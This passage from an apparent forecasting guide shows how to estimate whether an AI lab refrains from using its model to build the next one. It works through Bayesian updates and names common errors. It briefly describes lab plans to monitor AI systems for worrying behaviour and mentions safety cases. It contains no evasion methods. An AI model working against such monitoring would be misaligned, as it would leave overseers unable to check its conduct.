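After the trigger, each day of waiting is informative. Assume that half the labs that fail to last 90 days give up by day 30, and three quarters by day 60. A lab that started with a 25% chance and is still holding back after 30 days has a chance of:

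0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

After 60 days, its chance rises to 57%. If the lab admits on day 61 that its researchers have been using the model to develop the next one, the answer is no, no matter how long customers have waited.

### Common errors

Double counting is easy to miss when the evidence comes from different sources. A press release, a newspaper article and a former employee's account may all describe the same costly delay. Observers can also double count pressure that the base rate already reflects. If the comparison cases involved close rivals, lowering the estimate because this lab has a close rival would count that pressure twice.

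Confusing intentions with capacity can make a forecast too high or too low. A lab may want to keep a model out of its own research but have no system for blocking access to it. Another may have excellent access controls, plenty of cash and a large safety team but choose to use the model anyway. If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance the lab will want to hold back, and a 60% chance it will be able to if it wants to, the estimated chance that it holds back should be 30%. Greenblatt's argument about safety cases depends on the same distinction, because even a company determined to make a safety case might fail.

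Counting an untested promise as kept gives a lab credit for something it has not done. Zinner describes the plans in Anthropic's framework for when AI dramatically accelerates its progress. The company intends to record critical AI development work and to use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment.

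Before November 2026, counting these plans as costly restraint (a ratio of 2) would have raised a 20% estimate to 33%, while counting them as an ordinary written promise (a ratio of about 1.06) would have raised it only to 21%. Anthropic has now reported that it met the threshold, so observers can start checking which of the plans it carries out, and when.
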